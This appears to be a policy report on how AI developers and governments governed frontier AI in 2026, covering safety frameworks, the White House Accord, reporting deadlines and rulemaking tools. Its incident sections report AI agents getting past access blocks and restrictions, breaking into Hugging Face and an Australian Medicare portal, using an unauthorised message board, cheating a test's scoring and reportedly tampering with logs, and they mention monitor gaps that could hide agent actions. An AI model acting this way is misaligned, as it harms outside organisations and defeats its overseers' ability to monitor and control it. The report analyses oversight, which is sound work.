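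The table also leaves out two things that make the real situation worse. There are more than two developers, so the least careful one can set the pace for the rest, and a formal agreement among all of them to delay products might raise antitrust problems. The table also counts only the companies' payoffs, and two developers could both be content to ship a model that puts everyone else at risk.

### How the frameworks changed

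The three best-known frameworks have changed quickly. Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made seven main revisions between them.

| Developer | First version | Main revisions to February 2026 | Stricter or broader | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024, March 2025, May 2025, February 2026 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; regular risk reports | Longer gap between tests; narrower security standard; no firm pledge to pause |
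| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | Research on models that hide abilities or undermine safeguards | Persuasion no longer a tracked risk; clause on rivals |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025, September 2025 | Recommended security levels; harmful manipulation; more on loss of control | Clause on rivals |

Some rules were loosened for sensible reasons. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six because it thought rushing made the tests worse. It also volunteered that it had finished one round three days late under the old rule, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide its lapses.

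The timing of another change looks worse. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle the model. Eight days later, it announced that Claude Opus 4 was its first model under that standard. The narrower standard may well have been more realistic, since few companies can stop a skilled insider. But Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, and nobody outside the company had a say.

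The clauses about rivals result from the two-developer problem. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

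Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It dropped the original policy's commitment to pause training if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of this commitment, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

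Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its place at the frontier, where it can do the most useful safety research. It also said that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped, and that governments had not produced the rules it had expected.

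The two-developer example supports part of this. If B is going to ship anyway, A loses its payoff by pausing and doesn't stop B. A company with a large lead can pause for a while without falling behind, so a condition about leads makes some sense. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it has such a lead. It could also drop its old pledge as easily as it had made it once the pledge became a burden. Companies do still pause voluntarily, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026, but they aren't required to.

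Companies have usually faced few consequences for breaking voluntary promises. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they test for and manage serious risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and little came of the dispute after that.

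Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the company still writes the framework and can loosen it if it publishes the new version with an explanation. A million dollars is also small next to the revenue from a frontier model, so in the terms of the example, the fine is probably well below 2.

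### How well companies score

Several groups have tried to measure whether AI companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which the Biden administration secured in 2023. It applied a detailed scoring guide to the companies' public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

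A company that scores zero on security may have left its weights unprotected, or it may have good defences that it hasn't disclosed. Outsiders can't tell which, and that is already a failure if the promise was meant to earn public trust.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science. Almost none of them specified a capability level at which they would stop development. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company with a weak framework could still behave well.

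The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for much stricter controls on AI, asks independent experts to grade companies on a wider range of safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or slightly lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems far more capable than today's. The institute's aims probably influence what it measures, but the two academic-style studies support the same conclusion without relying on its grades.

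These scores do not oblige anyone to act. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a common definition of accountability with three parts: outsiders can see what an organisation did, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. Public scoring provides only the first part. Rost rates the US regulator of medical devices "strong" because it can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. Voluntary commitments by AI developers have the weakest design of the six arrangements in the paper, even though they govern the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one author's judgement.

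### The unpublished review framework

The federal government could in principle provide the other two parts, but in 2026 it chose voluntary arrangements instead. The executive order of June 2 set up the 30-day reviews before release and gave officials 60 days to write a framework for them. On August 4, the White House went over the draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

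Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the framework's contents from press reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The June order lets the government classify the benchmarks it uses and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify. Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single agency.

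According to reports, companies should submit a model for review when it is almost ready to launch, rather than earlier in training. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, and the company's own staff would have limited access to it. This limit on staff access is unusual, because most proposals overlook the use of unreleased models inside a company. But the limit would start late, and the review would do nothing about what an unreleased model does in the months before, as in the Hugging Face breach.

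The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Review before release matters most for these models because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Some smaller developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each called the June order an important step and that Google took a similar view. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions with broad outside input. Two months later, most people on the outside could not read this framework.

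People who otherwise disagree about AI opposed the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", while Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute feared an arbitrary de facto licensing scheme. In a September 9 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 groups asked the president to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but worried that a framework known only to the largest companies could give those companies a market advantage and encourage capture, in which a rule-maker comes to serve the firms it is meant to govern.

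A company faces no formal penalty for refusing a review, but officials could still use export controls to put informal pressure on it. Forlini reported that such controls effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June until the company strengthened their security. The threat of similar controls could easily outweigh the gain from releasing a model early, if companies knew what would trigger them.

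### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. Some commentary from October refers to it only by its subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The accord describes four layers of checks, which National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out in detail:

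1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

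The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. The line about hacking clearly came from incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord leaves open who would judge a breach and sets no penalty for one. It also has no rules on who may act as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be or whether anyone has to publish the findings. An auditor that the company picks and pays could still do honest work, but the public would have to take the company's word for the result.

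A former official of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticizes the accord more sharply in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The law requires the safety agreements that CFIUS negotiates with companies to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The former official argues that no government lawyer would allow those words in a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken them.

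This is a little too harsh on the text. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of it, the signatories also write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Some of the promises are easy to check, such as hiring an outside auditor and setting up a board committee. It is harder to check whether a company's internal controls are "robust". Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, complained that the accord neither defines that word nor offers a way to measure it.

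Companies that break their promises might also face a legal consequence that the accord doesn't mention. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against companies that deceive them, and a broken public promise can count as deception. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The risk of FTC action gives companies a reason to keep the specific promises they have made, but also to make future promises vaguer.

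Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. In early October he set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring. Its tasks include studying whether existing liability law can be applied to AI companies. Its work could therefore lead to stronger penalties, but by late October it had just begun to meet.

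Supporters see the missing detail as a strength. National Law Review argues that a duty to have working controls and independent tests will probably stay useful longer than a list of technical requirements. Congress could later turn the same four layers into law, and the accord leaves that possibility open. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, also calls the accord a positive step in many ways but lists questions it leaves unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks it leaves room for innovation in safety as well as in capabilities. His colleague Robin Jia doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith after the hacking incidents. Both spoke to the Associated Press, whose report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*,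 adds that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers.

There is a reasonable case for the accord as a first draft of a law. But it has a gap when it comes to urgent decisions, because no signatory promises to hold a release or stop a training run, and better definitions would not fix that. An auditor could find a serious problem, the board committee could read the report, and the company could still ship the model while it worked on a fix. The accord also doesn't address pacing, as the AI critic Gary Marcus noted, although several of the same executives had publicly agreed two weeks earlier that the industry should slow down at the frontier. Amodei and Altman had also promised at that time to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

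### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried something similar in the late 1980s. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public no longer trusted chemical companies. Their American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Every member had to sign up, but in its first decade the programme had no outside audits, and the association did not expel members for ignoring the codes.

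*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation program worked. Companies had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government, so the researchers could follow the program's members and non-members from 1987 to 1996 without relying on the companies' claims about themselves. They weighted the releases by how toxic each chemical was and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

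King and Lenox found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. A member could still truthfully point to its own progress, because the whole industry became cleaner in those years. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were also more likely to be members. One explanation is that a poor performer can benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for the changes.

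Membership was not random, so members might have improved slowly for reasons other than membership. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for this by comparing members' plants with statistically similar non-member plants. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

The same two researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by more than two thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its workers and makes the news, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI developers have similar reasons to prevent a breach that would embarrass them within days. They have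 much weaker reasons to hold back a model whose dangers would fall mostly on other people, or would show up only after a rival had taken the market.

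## How fast did companies and governments react to the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their models had accessed outside computer systems without permission during research or testing, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). The dates of these incidents give a rough measure of response times. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, is the most fully documented.

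### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but intended the agents to work separately and in isolation. Instead, many of them reached the internet, traded information on an unauthorised message board and looked for answers to the test. Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems on July 11–13, according to OpenAI's technical report. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the break-in, and agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part.

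Hugging Face reacted first. It cut off the agents on July 13, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach. On July 16 it announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement, although it did not yet know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

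On July 19, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and staff began stopping the tests that day. On July 20, they connected the activity to Hugging Face, notified the company and took wider containment measures. OpenAI made its role public on July 21. The full shutdown took longer. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

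Containment was fast, taking a day from the July 19 alarm, but there had been earlier signs of danger. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the tests, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop the tests. On July 5, after an outage, staff took the affected service offline and closed some of the gaps. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

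Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI explains part of the failure in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen agents using one in May.

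OpenAI took 23 days to contain its agents after the June 27 alert, or about eight weeks counting from late May. Its staff could have stopped the tests in that time without a new law or anyone's permission if they had passed on a warning and taken it seriously. An official with the power to order a halt would have done no better without hearing of the warning.

Outside researchers could check only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

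OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week covers what the agents did but not the warnings in May and June or the response after July 19, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates that matter most for its response time. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models themselves. METR also suggests narrower first investigations that would give the public basic facts sooner.

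### The Medicare portal

Among the incidents with a full set of dates, the slowest response was to one that began in Australia. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got in anyway and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

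Most reports date the Medicare breach to June 18, which was early on June 19 in Australia. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach publicly two weeks later. Albanese said OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government, and Tom's Hardware repeats this figure in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure counts from June 18, and on Australian dates the delay was 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. Based on those dates, the 97 days between the breach and Albanese's announcement divide as follows.

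| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| The breach happens, and OpenAI has recorded it by August 12 | 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 29 days |
| The Australian government has the email but has not told the public | 14 days |

OpenAI may have noticed the breach somewhat before August 12, which would shorten the first stage and lengthen the second. Either way, more than 80 of the 97 days passed before anyone in Australia could have acted. The agency that runs the portal might never have found the breach by itself, as OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6.

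The government also lost time. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours. The weekend then passed before staff began to check the claim. They told the national cyber security centre on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. In some of the messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

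Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Waiting has some merit, since an early notice can be wrong and send a victim's staff after a problem that doesn't exist. But an agency can take a portal offline or check its logs without knowing why an agent broke in. Kwon now accepts that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

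OpenAI had taken almost the opposite approach three weeks earlier. On September 16, it published a framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehave, along with six reports, none of them about the Medicare breach. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", which Tom's Hardware says allows such a delay for security reasons. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had switched to notifying victims first and investigating with them. It had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

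### The intervals side by side

The other companies' incidents have fewer public dates. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic announced the breaches on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that the tests went back to April. Google confirmed in September that one of its models had done something similar in May. Meta confirmed a breach in August, after the news site The Information reported it, but has not named the company affected. Tom's Guide reports that all three companies traced their incidents to badly configured tests that left the models connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had worked around restrictions.

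The table counts each interval from the start of the incident. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Start | Developer noticed | Containment began | Developer told those affected | Public heard | Developer changed its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11 | 8 days | 2 days (Hugging Face), 8 days (OpenAI) | 9 days | 5 days | 38 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | up to 54 days | – | 83 days | 97 days | up to 109 days |
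| Internet access during training (OpenAI) | September 20 | same day | same day | – | about 5 days | up to 11 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | from April | – | – | – | 3 to 4 months | – |
| Test incident (Google) | May | – | – | – | 3 to 5 months | – |

Containment began before disclosure in the two incidents that have dates for both, though this is a small sample and both incidents are OpenAI's. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had kept its access, so there may have been nothing left to contain. The incidents differed more in how long the developer took to notice them and take them seriously. OpenAI acted within about a day of the July 19 alert and of the September incident, but it let the tests continue after the June 27 alert. Older incidents that it discovered in its records had gone unnoticed for weeks or months.

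The table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it omits incidents that nobody has found. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorised test edits by OpenAI agents only when it searched for them, and readers had never seen the edits. The agents' millions of automated queries may also have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026), a Hungarian report from mid-October. If so, their role in the outage stayed unknown for about five months.

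More cases are likely to appear. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that by early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI has not said how many of those cases were successful break-ins. It is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* adds that the search goes back to November 2025. OpenAI considers the Hugging Face breach the most severe case so far, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

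OpenAI's list of incidents may be long because the company searched more thoroughly, not because its agents behave worse than other companies' agents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face breach and found no similar case involving Australian government websites. No outsider has compared the two searches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that it started because of the Hugging Face breach, so one disclosure seems to have brought older incidents to light.

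### The pauses

OpenAI paused several kinds of work after July. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the summer pauses to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the company's safety framework.

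| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Varied by project, from just after the breach | A separate check of each project under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Tighter security, attack tests and wider monitoring |
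| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Smaller training runs to test behaviour and safeguards |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, from September 20 to October 1 | Tests in which its own agents tried to escape, then repairs |

The August 28 date comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September. Anthropic also paused some work. It said in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

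Both companies made these decisions themselves, including the decision to start again. This let OpenAI act quickly in September. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected training run after an agent got round its internet restrictions on September 20, and the wider pause dates from the same day. Deciding alone also meant that outsiders had little idea what was going on. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

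OpenAI says that before it resumed training, its tests found several ways for agents to reach the internet, and it closed them. It found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

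The pauses are evidence against the simplest form of the competition argument, in which a company never holds back while its rivals carry on. OpenAI says they brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. But the pauses were short. On the four-month doubling estimate, 11 days is about a tenth of one doubling. They also followed events that had embarrassed the company, so they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a private warning like the one it had in June, when it kept going.

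OpenAI has since changed the rule for that situation. Its new monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they are still unsure after 30 minutes whether the alarm is real, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the tests continued unless someone saw a reason to stop them. The new rule suits an agent that can do harm while people are still discussing what it is doing.

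OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule on August 18, 29 days after it linked its agents to the breach. That is much less than the 401-day median that Cato found for major US rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its whole Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could weaken the 30-minute rule just as quickly, and no outside body checks whether staff follow it.

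### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also held back a product before it had harmed anyone. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model did not quite meet the standard for staying within what users had authorised or for telling them what work it had done. Her explanation appears in *Le président sud-coréen estime que des modèles d'IA ont été utilisés*, a French news report from October.

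This is how self-governance is supposed to work. The people who ran the tests saw a problem, and OpenAI acted on it without waiting for a regulator. But the company was under unusual pressure, less than a week after the Australian announcement. GPT-6.1 was also an update to an existing model, so delaying it probably cost less than delaying a new one. Outsiders do not know how far the model fell short, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI would make the same decision about a more valuable product.

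Holding back a release also leaves the model inside the company. Every incident in the table happened during research, training or testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have prevented none of them.

### Reporting deadlines

Two state laws and one European code set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to officials. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The table shows how the standard deadlines would have applied to OpenAI's two best-documented cases if the rules had covered both.

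| Rule | Deadline | Hugging Face, discovered July 20 | Medicare, discovered by August 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | July 23 | August 15 |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | July 25 | August 17 |
| SB 53 | 15 days | August 4 | August 27 |
| What OpenAI did | – | Told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 | Told Australia on September 10 |

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face came soon enough to meet all three deadlines, but it was a public statement rather than a formal report to a regulator. Its notice to Australia came two weeks after the longest deadline had passed.

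Probably none of the three rules required a report on the Medicare breach. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. SB 53 was in force, but its definition of a "critical safety incident" mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face breach meets this definition, since Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, but the Medicare breach, an intrusion into a portal of health statistics, almost certainly does not.

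The EU code has a different gap. It applies to models on the European market, and the AI Act largely excludes models that a company uses only for research before release. An internal model was responsible for the Medicare breach and for most of the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face breach in July might have brought that case under the code, but the Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until August.

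Even a broader definition would leave two problems. These rules require reports only to regulators, so a company could meet its deadline in Sacramento or Brussels while Services Australia, which runs the portal, remained unaware of the breach. The deadline also runs from discovery, so it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. It could discourage companies from searching old records, because each discovery creates a duty to report. A duty to monitor agents while they work would address late discovery more directly. OpenAI says it would support mandatory reporting in Australia, and Kwon told the inquiry there that such a requirement would set "clear expectations".

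### What governments did

Governments opened investigations quickly, mostly using powers they already had. Australia set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation as soon as Albanese announced the breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The minister responsible asked staff to move the portal's data to a better protected site. Parliament's AI committee questioned Kwon 12 days after the announcement. The government is considering whether the breach was illegal under existing law.

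After customer data leaked from several banks in October, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung said he suspected that attackers had used AI models and called for an investigation. Nobody had confirmed this, but investigators could start without confirmation because the laws against breaking into a bank are technology-neutral in Rinehart's sense. But no government ordered OpenAI to stop a test or a training run, and in the Medicare case the government did not know there was anything to stop.

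New duties are taking longer. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposed shutdown power still need legislators' approval, and the White House accord is voluntary. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety bill in 2027, at least 196 days after the agent entered the Medicare portal.

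## How can a law let its details change quickly?

Under a flexible rule structure, legislators set the duty, the limits and the penalties, and a public body can change details such as the list of tests. If a test stops being useful, that body can replace it without reopening the debate about whether developers have to test at all.

The hard part is deciding what counts as a detail. If legislators put a computing threshold in the statute, the law goes out of date once developers can train dangerous models with less computing power. If they let an agency define the duty itself, unelected officials decide what companies may build, and a court may well object.

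Legislatures have several tools for this, and a single law can combine them.

| Tool | Who acts | Usual time | Does it bind companies? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The regulator | Weeks to months | No | The regulator replaces it |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | About four months or more | Yes | A new act or a court ruling |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and the Commission | Nine months for the first version | Indirectly, if they sign | A new version |
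| US interim final rule | The agency | Weeks to months | Yes | A final rule, a court ruling or a vote in Congress |
| Scheduled review | An agency advises and the legislature decides | Every year under SB 53 | No | – |
| Expiry date | Nobody has to | Fixed in advance | The rule does until that date | The legislature can renew the rule |
| Sandbox | The regulator and one company | Months | Only that company | The trial finishes |
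| Trigger | Whoever sees the test result or event | Hours to weeks | Yes, if it is in the law | The rule-maker resets it |
| Emergency order | An official | Hours to days | Yes | The official lifts it or a court blocks it |

### Guidance and delegated acts in the EU

The lightest option is for the law to state a broad principle and for guidance to explain how to meet it. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which engineers can't measure. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that added a numerical threshold. They roughly cover models that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train. The Commission can change that number without asking Parliament. But guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

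A delegated rule binds companies and is made by an agency or other body under a power granted by the legislature. The EU's main version is the delegated act, which can change only the "non-essential" parts of a law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use one to change the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk or add to the list of high-risk uses.

The Commission consults national experts, usually takes public comments for four weeks, and adopts the act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either blocks the act, and either can take back the whole power at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it. Even if drafting took no time, the comments and scrutiny would normally take about four months, which is about as long as task length takes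 to double.

The Commission can act more quickly on a single worrying model by designating it as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. It can do this, for instance, after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act gives little detail on how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks, so the code of practice supplies the method. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began on September 30, 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on successive drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, and some campaign groups complained that these gave developers too much influence. The experts published the final code on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

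OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that signs can point to the code as evidence that it meets its legal duties, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have the same duties but must show in some other way that they meet them. Any developer that breaches the Act, whether or not it signed, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

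This is an unusual mixture of soft and hard law. Experts can rewrite the code without a vote in Parliament, while the penalties stay in the Act. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, which is slow for frontier AI, but the code's open-ended duties make up for some of that. Its safety chapter names four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation). Signatories also have to look for others, and if they discover a new danger, they can't just wait for the next edition.

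### Interim rules, reviews and expiry dates

In the United States, an agency can bind companies quickly through an interim final rule, usually by finding "good cause" to take comments afterwards. Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly and are unsympathetic when an agency's own delay created the urgency. An AI agency could probably cite a surprising test result as good cause, but it would have more trouble citing a danger that developers had been warning about for a year. A statute could avoid some of these problems by listing the findings that justify an interim rule. It could also set a deadline for the final rule, because an interim rule can otherwise stay in force for years.

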